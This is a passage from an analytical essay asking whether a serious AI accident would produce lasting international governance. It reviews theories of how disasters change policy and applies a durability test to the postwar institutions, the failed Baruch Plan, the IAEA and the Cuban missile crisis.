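# Would a serious AI accident lead to lasting international governance or only brief attention?

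## How disasters are thought to change policy, and how to tell lasting change from a gesture

Governments have written many of their safety rules after disasters. Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy likewise expect states to agree on joint rules for the most capable systems only after a serious accident. International governance here means rules or standing institutions that reach across borders, such as a treaty, an inspectorate or an emergency line between governments. An accident might lead to lasting governance of this kind, or to a few months of alarm, a summit and little else.

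In AI debate, a "warning shot" is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. The event may do real damage or be a near miss. It has this effect only if people accept it as evidence about a much worse event, and they may not. A government could treat a harmful AI failure as an ordinary product fault or a crime, and draw no conclusion about more capable systems.

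Even if everyone accepts an AI accident as a warning, it will lead to lasting international governance only if attention turns into decisions, several governments' decisions are compatible, and the result outlasts the attention. Political scientists have studied how attention leads to decisions for about half a century, mostly in US domestic policy. Their four main accounts differ on how much an accident can achieve by itself.

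### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to know why governments take up some problems and ignore others that look just as pressing. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his framework as a tool for ambiguous situations, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run side by side.

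The problem stream holds the problems that compete for officials' attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) says these can become visible through worsening statistics, reviews that find failures in existing programmes, or a crisis. Kingdon thought that statistics and reviews often fail to move anyone, and that problems need "a little push", which a disaster can supply. The policy stream holds the solutions that people have developed and are promoting. The politics stream consists of the party balance in government, interest groups' preferences and the national mood, meaning officials' own sense of what the public wants.

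Large change becomes possible when the three streams meet. Suppose a chemical plant explodes, and officials who had never thought about chemical safety now want to know what can be done. A policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for a person or group with a proposal ready, presents that proposal as the answer, even if it was written years earlier for another purpose. The people in office may pass it if they have a motive to accept it and enough votes. The policy window is the short period in which this can happen.

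Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that advocates may have to prepare solutions in advance, because policymakers often turn to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch. They add that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone uses them. On this account, an accident mainly determines when a reform happens, and the content of the reform comes from proposals that already existed.

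Kingdon based his framework on national politics, and its conditions are harder to meet for a treaty. The politics stream has to be favourable in several countries at once, but an accident that changes the political mood in one country may not change it in another, or may be seen there as a rival's misfortune.

### Birkland on which disasters move policy

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for crises and disasters but also for powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland (2018), a political scientist who studies disaster policy, argued that this was too broad. He had proposed a narrower definition two decades earlier. As DeLeo and colleagues quote it, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and policymakers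 and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

That last condition matters politically because officials who hear of a danger long before the public does can prepare a response or play the danger down. A sudden event removes that advantage.

Birkland called events that meet the definition *potential* focusing events, because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get. An actual focusing event changes what government works on, which many disasters never do. Most bring a burst of bad press and some official concern, but the agenda changes only when government begins to explore what it could do about the failures the event exposed. A warning shot can easily qualify as a potential focusing event, because the definition includes events that only foreshadow harm.

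Birkland's main evidence on what else policy change depends on comes from *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Bills to regulate oil spill cleanup had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989. The damage was visible, and public outrage, which was all on one side, broke the deadlock. Because a bill was already waiting, the groups involved could turn that outrage into a law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was also famous but had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and it fed an existing fight between entrenched supporters and opponents of nuclear power.

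Birkland found a similar contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes, which do comparable kinds of damage. His lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), list many laws that followed earthquakes. After the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, California required safer school buildings. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to laws on hospitals and on building near faults, and in 1977 Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards. A national programme for windstorms came only in 2004. As far as Birkland could tell, only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, had influenced state policy as much as the big earthquakes had.

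Part of his explanation is physical. Forecasters can warn of a hurricane, so people evacuate and learn to live with the risk, while an earthquake comes without warning and inspires more dread. Large earthquakes had also struck the same state repeatedly. But he gave much of the credit to seismologists and structural engineers, who had formed professional societies from 1906 onward and pressed for a national programme. They had an influential ally in Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. Their remedies relied on engineering, whereas protection against hurricanes tends to require unpopular limits on where people may build. The comparable professional community for hurricanes was small. Witnesses at congressional hearings on earthquakes talked about the national programme when no disaster had just happened, while witnesses at hearings on hurricanes talked about disaster relief whether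 or not a storm had just struck.

The history of earthquakes is also evidence against the idea that one shock is enough. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, local boosters mostly denied the danger, and they did so again after the Santa Barbara earthquake of 1925. DeLeo and colleagues cite research which found that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open instead as experience of the same problem accumulates. They also give the example of school shootings in the United States, which regularly dominate the news but seldom change policy, because the issue is so divisive that each side's account of the problem crowds out the other's.

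What about a danger that has no single dramatic day? DeLeo and colleagues took up that question during the COVID-19 pandemic, which commentators everywhere were calling a focusing event. By Birkland's definition it was a poor fit. It was global, it developed over weeks, and American officials knew of it before the public did. It still took over the agenda of Congress. DeLeo and colleagues therefore proposed sorting crises by how fast the signs of trouble pile up and how long the effects last:

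- A fast and brief crisis, such as the SARS outbreak of 2003, gets a great deal of attention, but it fades before officials learn much from it.
- A fast and long crisis, such as COVID-19, can open several windows, though governments spend most of them on relief.
- A slow and long one, such as the avian influenza outbreak of the 2000s, gives officials time to prepare for something worse.
- A slow and brief one, such as the smaller Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s, mostly passes policymakers by.

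AI accidents could take any of these forms. A string of minor incidents over several years would have different political effects from a single sudden disaster, even if the total damage were the same.

### Punctuated equilibrium: long stillness and rare jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why most policy hardly changes from year to year, yet the same institutions occasionally produce enormous shifts. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, explains both by governments' limited attention. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) later reviewed the theory in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*.

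A president or a legislature can deal seriously with only a few matters at a time. Everything else goes to small communities of specialists, made up of officials, committee members, companies and interest groups who handle one subject away from public view. This lets thousands of subjects move forward at once. Baumgartner and Jones use the term "policy monopoly" for cases where a single interest dominates such a community. A policy monopoly depends on an institution responsible for the subject and a simple, attractive public image that supports the existing policy. Civilian nuclear power in the United States once had both, and outsiders stayed out of nuclear policy while people associated the technology with progress and expertise.

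Inside a monopoly, pressure for change meets resistance, and small adjustments bring things back to where they were. The theory's term for this is negative feedback, as in a thermostat. Sometimes, though, the image changes. Opponents of nuclear power linked it with danger and environmental damage, and its monopoly began to break down. New participants then feel entitled to a say, their involvement attracts the press, and the coverage draws in still more participants. Once this positive feedback takes hold, each change makes the next one larger, and a modest event can have very large effects.

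The review uses federal crime policy in the 1960s as its example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on crime rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Then the three measures stopped moving together, and specialists went back to handling the issue. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can identify one of the three as the primary cause, since each reinforced the others. Crime was rising, and riots had broken out in many cities, but no single disaster explains the jump.

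The review compares policy to a pile of sand onto which someone drops grains one by one. Most grains do nothing, some set off small slides, and occasionally one no bigger than the others sets off a huge slide. Policy can likewise change suddenly after a great shock or after minor events that add up, so the size of an AI accident is a poor guide to the size of the response.

Government budgets offer a way to test this pattern with numbers. If officials' attention is limited, most yearly changes to a budget should be tiny, a few should be large, and moderate ones should be scarce. Officials keep using the same few criteria for a programme until something forces them to reconsider, so its budget barely changes in most years, even as the mismatch between the budget and the world grows. When they do look again, they often judge the programme by different criteria, and the new figure can be far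 from the old one. If officials instead adjusted each budget steadily to many separate pressures, the yearly changes would roughly follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, because sums of many small independent influences tend towards that shape.

Baumgartner, Jones and their co-workers tested this on American federal budgets from 1947 to 2003. They plotted the annual percentage change, corrected for inflation, in each of sixty categories of programme spending. The distribution was leptokurtic, meaning that it had a tall, thin peak of tiny changes, fewer moderate changes than a normal curve and many more extreme ones. The usual measure of this shape, kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, with distance measured in standard deviations. It equals 3 for a normal curve, and a few extreme years can raise it sharply. But the budget data still departed widely from the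 normal curve after the researchers dropped the top 5 per cent of outliers.

Budgets are a good test of the claim that policy stays still for long periods and then jumps. They are a weaker guide to the effects of accidents, because a budget can jump for unrelated reasons, such as a change of party in Congress. Reaching the national agenda also doesn't guarantee change. According to the review, opponents often weaken reforms at the decision stage.

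When a monopoly does collapse, however, the theory gives a reason to expect the change to last. Newcomers rewrite the rules and set up new institutions while they have the upper hand. Those institutions remain after the public loses interest, and during the long period of stability that follows, the inertia that once blocked reform protects them.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs gave a more pessimistic account in a 1972 article about public concern for the environment. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages. In the first, the "pre-problem" stage, as Matthew Cahn summarises it, experts and advocates recognise the danger but the wider public does not. In the second, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", a crisis makes the danger widely known, and people believe that society can solve it. In the third, they realise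 what a solution would cost. Interest gradually declines in the fourth. In the fifth, the problem enters what Downs called a "twilight realm" of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

The third stage is central to Downs's argument. In his account, public support weakens because people learn that real progress would cost money or disturb arrangements that benefit many of them, not simply because they get bored. This suggests that an AI accident could produce wide agreement that "something must be done", but that the agreement would weaken once people learned that action meant slower products, foreign inspectors or a lost lead over a rival.

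What governments create can outlast public interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* compared the cycle with the record of government organisations and found that organisational activity peaks during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. Downs wrote in his 1972 article that the institutions and programmes governments create at the height of concern almost always persist, and often have some impact, after attention moves elsewhere, but he was pessimistic about the public's willingness to pay for a full solution. Birkland is more hopeful about how deep the change can go, and DeLeo and colleagues give two of his cases. The *Exxon Valdez* spill substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to oil spills, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed aviation security worldwide.

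### What each account predicts after an accident

| Account | What should follow an accident | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's streams | A large response where advocates had a workable proposal and governments had a motive to adopt it. Elsewhere the window closes unused. | Lasting agreements that nobody had drafted or argued for beforehand, or repeated failure where proposal, problem and politics all lined up. |
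| Birkland's focusing events | Different responses to accidents of similar size, depending on how visible the harm is and how the groups around the issue stand. | Deaths and damage alone account for the response, whoever was organised. |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Usually very little. Rarely, a very large change, with institutions that stay when attention goes. | Moderate reforms in proportion to each accident, or new institutions that regularly collapse once the public looks away. |
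| Downs's cycle | Intense alarm, then weakening support as the costs become plain. New institutions usually survive, with some effect. | States accept heavy costs and tighten the rules years after public interest has fallen. |

Some of these accounts are harder to refute than others, but a single accident that led to no policy change would be consistent with all four. Kingdon's framework is most informative when an analyst identifies the streams before the outcome is known, because someone who already knows that a law passed can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that preceded it. Birkland's word "potential" creates a similar difficulty, since any disaster that changed no policy can be counted as one that never became focal. Punctuated equilibrium makes more precise claims about large collections of decisions than about any single decision.

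These theories lead to different predictions about the years after press coverage ends. A treaty signed eight months after a disaster would fit Kingdon, Birkland, and Baumgartner and Jones, but Downs could also explain it as a product of the enthusiastic stage. Its survival fifteen years later would not distinguish the theories either, since Downs also expected new institutions to persist. The burdens its members accept are better evidence. If members were still carrying heavy burdens under the treaty, and adding to them, long after the public had lost interest, that would be hard to reconcile with Downs's third stage. If the treaty body survived and did some good, but members had backed away from the most burdensome parts, that would support Downs. Testing the theories therefore requires a record that covers many years after the disaster.

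### The durability test

New law is weak evidence of real change. DeLeo and colleagues counted eleven statutes that the United States Congress passed in response to COVID-19 between March 2020 and the third quarter of that year, one of them worth 2 trillion dollars. All of them dealt with the effects of the current pandemic, and none was designed to prevent the next one. The weakest kind of response is symbolic, meaning a declaration, inquiry, summit or bill that shows concern but binds nobody, funds nothing and changes no conduct.

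Five questions separate such gestures from lasting change, and they apply here to every response, whether to an AI incident or to an older crisis:

1. Is the response binding, or does it have its own staff and money?
2. Does it still work ten years on?
3. Did governments use it in the next emergency?
4. Did it change the conduct of the states or firms that matter?
5. Did it survive the hostility or exit of a major power?

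The first of these questions is whether an arrangement has legal force or independent resources. Either counts, because an arrangement without treaty status can still last if somebody is paid to run it. The history of American disaster policy gives reasons for asking this question. In 1956 Congress passed a flood insurance act, but the programme never started because the House of Representatives refused to fund it. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes a later case, Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) created in 1997 to help communities reduce damage before disasters struck. When an earthquake hit Washington State in 2001, supporters credited the project with limiting the damage in Seattle. The Bush administration ended it that same year, and an attempt in Congress to restore its 25 million dollars of funding failed. Birkland thinks the project was easy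 to end partly because it was an initiative of FEMA's director and no statute required it. Few local champions defended it.

Ten years is a conventional cutoff, chosen because it is longer than most news cycles and most governments last. To "still work", an institution must do more than exist legally, so a treaty body that no longer meets fails the second question even if no state has repealed the treaty.

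The third question is whether governments use the arrangement in the next crisis or bypass it. Many emergency arrangements look sound in quiet times. Some remain untested because no comparable emergency has occurred.

Conduct is the hardest of the five to establish, and probably the most important. By 2000 Congress had made reducing disaster damage in advance a goal of several laws, and states had to draw up plans to get some federal funding. Birkland nonetheless judged that officials' behaviour had not changed, because generous relief after a disaster wins more political credit than prevention before it. From 1988 to mid-1996 the main federal grant scheme for prevention spent less than 2 per cent of what the government spent on general disaster relief. International rules have to change the conduct of the states and companies able to cause the harm, so a treaty changes very little if it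 binds a hundred countries without the dangerous technology but leaves out the two or three that have it.

The last question has no close counterpart in domestic policy, because a national law binds its opponents until they repeal it, whereas a state can usually leave a treaty, cut off its funding or ignore it. When a powerful state does so, the others have to decide whether to carry on. The fifth question also remains unanswered where no major power has yet turned against an arrangement.

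A response can do well on all five and still be a mistake, because the test measures whether change lasted, not whether governments drew the right lesson. After September 11 the United States created the Department of Homeland Security and moved FEMA into it. The department is established in binding law, funded and more than twenty years old. But Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* argued that the attacks had revealed no great fault in emergency management, which had performed reasonably well in New York and at the Pentagon. It also argued that the new emphasis on terrorism left the country significantly less able to deal with natural disasters, a weakness that Hurricane Katrina exposed in 2005.

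### Would it have come anyway?

A lasting agreement may follow a disaster because of the disaster, or because negotiators had nearly finished when it struck. The expectation that a serious AI accident would lead to international governance is a claim about cause, so each case needs a judgement on whether the disaster caused the agreement, separate from whether the agreement lasted.

We cannot observe what would have happened without a disaster, but some evidence helps show whether it changed policy. If a draft was already moving towards adoption, the disaster probably did little more than speed it up. If a proposal had been stuck for years and then passed within months, that suggests the disaster made a difference. The fourteen-year deadlock before the *Exxon Valdez* spill is one of the clearest examples in this literature. If similar rules were adopted at about the same time in countries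 that did not suffer the disaster, or on related issues where no disaster occurred, there was a broader cause. What participants said at the time is also useful, but it needs some caution because politicians who have long wanted a reform have an incentive to say that a recent disaster requires it.

An accident will often be only part of the reason for an agreement. In Kingdon's scheme this nearly has to be true, because the event opens the policy window and earlier work supplies the proposal. The accident can then be the reason an agreement came in one year and not ten years later, even though the reasons for its contents are older.

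If a response began less than ten years ago, the verdict on the second question is "too early", however strong or weak the response looks now. As of December 2026, that applies to everything governments have set up since the end of 2016, including all their responses to COVID-19 and to the AI incidents of 2026.

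## The Second World War and the attempt to control atomic energy

The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and the governments that won it responded by founding the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, all of which still operate. After American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the same governments tried to put atomic energy under international control. That attempt failed, although hardly anyone disputed the danger.

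### Institutions designed during the war

Much of the postwar order was drafted before the war ended. The United Nations' *Preparatory Years* traces the ideas behind the UN Charter to 1941, before the United States entered the war. From 1942 British and American officials exchanged proposals for a new monetary system, with Britain as the weaker party. It depended on American war aid and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, had promised in return to help remove trade barriers.

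In July 1944 delegates from forty-four countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. In three weeks they agreed on the IMF, which would oversee a system of fixed exchange rates, and the World Bank, which would lend for reconstruction and development. The World Bank's own history attributes the conference's success to the years of planning before it. According to Federal Reserve History's *Creation of the Bretton Woods System*, the planners drew on the experience of the Great Depression and of earlier gold standards.

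Between August and October 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted the outline of the UN at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the main dispute over voting at Yalta in February 1945. According to the National WWII Museum's *The 1945 San Francisco Conference and the Creation of the United Nations*, delegates from fifty countries then worked from these texts in San Francisco. They signed the Charter on 26 June, and the US Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2 on 28 July, nine days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

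The bomb therefore had no part in creating these institutions. The war almost certainly helped create them, because the same countries had spent the 1930s putting up barriers against one another, and nothing comparable was close to adoption before the fighting began. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, though the war was unusual in lasting long enough for governments to write the proposals while it was still going on, which they could not do during an accident that is over in a day.

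### Why the order of 1945 outlasted the League of Nations

The First World War was a comparable shock, and it led to the League of Nations, which began work in 1920. President Woodrow Wilson championed the League, but the US Senate kept the country out. The League had a treaty and a permanent staff, but it did not reverse Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 or Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1935–36. Japan, Germany and Italy all left during the 1930s, and the remaining members dissolved it in 1946. So a catastrophe on this scale can lead to a binding institution that still fails when its members need it.

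The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry tried to explain the difference in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements that followed major wars. In his account, a state that comes out of a war far stronger than the others can dominate them, withdraw, or use its temporary strength to set up rules that will still favour it later. The third option may serve it better, because its advantage will shrink with time and holding weaker states down by force is expensive.

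Weaker states have reason to fear that such a power will exploit or abandon them. To win their consent, the strong state limits itself by joining institutions in which they have a voice and making commitments that are awkward to break. The weaker states gain some protection and accept the resulting order without constant coercion. Ikenberry thought this bargain was easiest when the gap in power was very wide and the states were democracies, whose open politics make their promises easier to judge. In 1945 the United States was much further ahead of its partners than in 1919, and this time it joined the institutions.

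Realist critics, among them Randall Schweller, replied that fear of the Soviet Union held the Western order together. The timing makes this a weak explanation of how the institutions began, since Bretton Woods and Dumbarton Oaks came before the Cold War and Soviet delegates attended both. It more plausibly explains why the Western allies kept cooperating afterwards. Ikenberry's argument also fits the IMF and the World Bank better than the UN Security Council, where the Charter gives five great powers a veto that largely frees them from the Council's rules. But the veto gave each of them a reason to stay, and a year later it became a central issue in the atomic negotiations.

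### The plan to own the atom

The delegates at San Francisco had made no provision for atomic weapons, which almost none of them knew about. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to discuss it. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to recommend a system.

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants to help prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, head of a public power agency, led the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. Their work appeared in March 1946 as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

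The consultants unanimously rejected the first idea they considered, which was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to catch cheats. Peaceful and military programmes share most steps, from mining to purified uranium or plutonium, so inspectors would have to watch every stage and work out what each plant was really for. They would need to know as much as the plants' operators, including about new methods the operators might be hiding. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on staff as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want such work, and the host country would resent the inspections. Worse, states that suspected each other of cheating would have a strong motive to start secret programmes of their own.

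They proposed taking the dangerous work away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and it alone would produce material fit for bombs. Countries could still do research and run some power reactors under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its own plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, everyone would know, and the other countries would have plants of their own and some time to react.

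The consultants based part of the plan on the belief that producers could "denature" nuclear fuel so that it was very hard to use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for people who work on AI governance, points out that this is not technically possible.

The transition caused more trouble than the final system. According to Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a history prepared for Congress, the consultants had not wanted to write about the transition. They feared that a timetable would imply distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted. The section they added put control of raw materials first and set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. It reassured American readers that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout, leaving the country "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed,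 and Soviet readers could see this too.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He kept the international authority but, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe, left more of the mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of uranium supplies an early step. He also added punishment for violations in his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

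The consultants had relied mainly on openness and early warning. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any state that broke the agreement, and he saw that a permanent member of the Security Council could block it. So he asked the great powers to give up their veto in such cases: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He wanted no delay because he estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would wait until the whole system of control was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

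Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any to destroy. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, a committee would study how to ensure compliance, and the veto would stay.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

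Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union kept a large army. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. If the Americans destroyed their bombs and talks on inspection then failed, the United States would have given up its main protection for nothing in return.

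Soviet leaders faced the reverse problem, because an early survey would show foreigners where Soviet uranium and atomic plants were, and so what to bomb. The United States could then find fault with some later stage, stop the process and keep its weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" in a plan that was supposed to abolish vetoes. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the situation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

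The positions did move a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. On 30 December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote. That afternoon ten members of the commission approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

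The vote was less of an American success than it looked. The report still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the dispute over what should come first was unresolved. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, was therefore too hopeful in telling readers of the *New York Herald Tribune* that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. In 1947 Soviet delegates proposed twelve amendments, some of which reopened that dispute, and the commission rejected them. By May 1948 its members admitted they were deadlocked. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks that November.

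### Bad terms, no trust, or no possible bargain

Many later writers blame the terms, and the veto clause is their best evidence. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause was worthless, because the only real penalty for a great power was war, and no Security Council vote could prevent other states from fighting one. Baruch had therefore provoked a dispute over a clause with little practical value. The United States would probably not have agreed to give up its veto more generally. Wu quotes a Senate committee's 1948 warning that all the great powers would oppose losing their veto over the use of force.

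Comparing the Baruch Plan with the American plan that preceded it helps show how much Baruch's changes mattered. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had no clause on the veto, but it also began with raw materials and left the bombs until later. When *Pravda* published the first detailed Soviet attack on the Baruch Plan, it concentrated on the stages and asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. That objection applied to both plans. Better terms might have made the Soviet Union look more obstructive, but they would not have settled which country had to act first.

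Distrust grew in early 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of the year American officials had given up on agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. However, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so the quarrels of 1946 cannot explain his decision. An earlier approach to the Soviet Union might have gone better. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued for a direct approach in September 1945. Nobody tried either in time, so this possibility is hard to rule out.

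The evidence is strongest for the bleakest explanation, that no possible deal was better for both governments than having none. The historian David Holloway examined cables from Stalin's personal papers for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The cables show that Stalin and Molotov took great care over their position at the UN, but Holloway does not infer that they thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was too backward to build a bomb soon, which made the US monopoly look worth keeping.

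Inspection was also a problem that goodwill could not easily remove. If it were thorough enough to satisfy the United States, it would have exposed Soviet secrets and military targets, while anything light enough for Stalin would have left the Americans unsure whether the Soviets were complying. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each probably enough to make the talks fail. They think only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of power between the two countries, would have changed the result. Wu doubts that anyone can say in retrospect whether changing one or more factors would have rescued the talks. Historians also know more about American decisions than Soviet ones. Still, Stalin's order of August 1945 is hard to reconcile with the view that better diplomacy in 1946 would have been enough.

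This also shows the limits of Ikenberry's argument. In 1946 the United States was again a dominant state offering to bind itself. Its partners at Bretton Woods had needed American money and could expect to receive it. Stalin could build his own bomb, so he needed nothing that only the Americans could give him, and the limits the United States offered to accept would not take effect for years.

Researchers on AI mostly treat the episode as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work it covers, argue that a rival cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe advise care with the comparison because private companies build most AI, far more people have the relevant knowledge, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than they can check an AI project. The negotiators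 of 1946 also had two destroyed cities as proof of the danger. That proof led both powers to negotiate, but it did not change what either would give up.

### A narrower agency in 1957

In December 1953, nine months after Stalin's death, President Eisenhower proposed a new international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States had lost its monopoly on atomic weapons, and it hoped to supply the reactors other countries wanted without spreading weapons. No accident had prompted the proposal. Governments agreed on a statute in 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into existence in July 1957.

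That was eleven years after Baruch's speech and almost twelve after Hiroshima. The new agency helped states with civilian technology and checked that they did not use what they received through it for military purposes. It did not own the world's uranium or have a monopoly on dangerous work, and it could not stop a country from building bombs. By then Britain had the bomb as well. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

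General inspection took even longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material, but it exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. The consultants of 1946 had wanted to end national control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. A quarter of a century later, most countries accepted inspection, but the most heavily armed ones remained largely outside it.

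### The durability test

| Question | UN, IMF and World Bank | International control as proposed in 1946 | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, or with its own staff and money? | Yes | No. The UN commission could only recommend | Yes |
| Still working ten years on? | Yes | No. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952 | Yes |
| Used in the next emergency? | Yes, but unevenly | No | Yes, including after reactor accidents |
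| Changed the conduct that matters? | Partly | No | Partly |
| Survived a major power's hostility or exit? | Yes | No | Yes, in one brief case |

The Korean War and the Suez crisis tested the postwar institutions early. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the Security Council could recommend military help only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the General Assembly sent a peacekeeping force and Britain borrowed from the IMF. The veto usually kept the Council from acting when a permanent member's interests were at stake, and the Charter's ban on aggressive war has not reliably restrained the great powers.

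The Soviet Union never joined the IMF or the World Bank, and both operated without it. The IMF faced a harder test when its strongest member, the United States, stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971. Within two years, the fixed exchange rates that the IMF had existed to protect were gone. The IMF survived by turning to other work, mainly lending to countries in financial trouble. It outlived the most burdensome promise its members had made, a pattern Downs would have recognised.

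The IAEA's record on conduct varies between states. Most countries without nuclear weapons have accepted its inspectors and have not built a bomb, though Iraq ran a secret programme while under inspection, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and later tested a weapon. The agency did not stop the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which first accepted a treaty limit on their own nuclear testing in 1963. It did keep operating despite hostility from a major power when the United States suspended its participation in 1982 in a dispute over Israel's credentials. The Americans returned the following year.

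## The Cuban missile crisis and the Moscow–Washington hotline

In 1948 the United States and the Soviet Union reached deadlock over the control of atomic energy. In 1963 they signed two agreements on nuclear dangers within seven weeks. In June they agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct link between their leaders, and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

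The Cuban missile crisis had taken place the previous October. American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and both governments prepared for a war that neither wanted. It was a near miss, an event in which the feared harm almost happened.

### Messages that arrived half a day late

On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent Kennedy a long private letter suggesting that the Soviet Union would have no need to keep forces in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. According to the chronology by Chang and Kornbluh (1998), the last of the letter's four parts reached Washington about twelve hours after the US embassy in Moscow received it. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow began broadcasting a second message, which also demanded that the United States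 remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers spent much of the day debating how to respond to the two conflicting offers. Kennedy answered the first, and also gave his reply to the press to avoid further delay. He had his brother Robert secretly assure the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the missiles from Turkey.

Khrushchev announced by radio on 28 October that he would withdraw his missiles. Kennedy replied before he had the official text, as he explained in his letter (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, received his instructions an hour and a half after the broadcast. In his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* (1962), he blamed the telegraph station for the delay.

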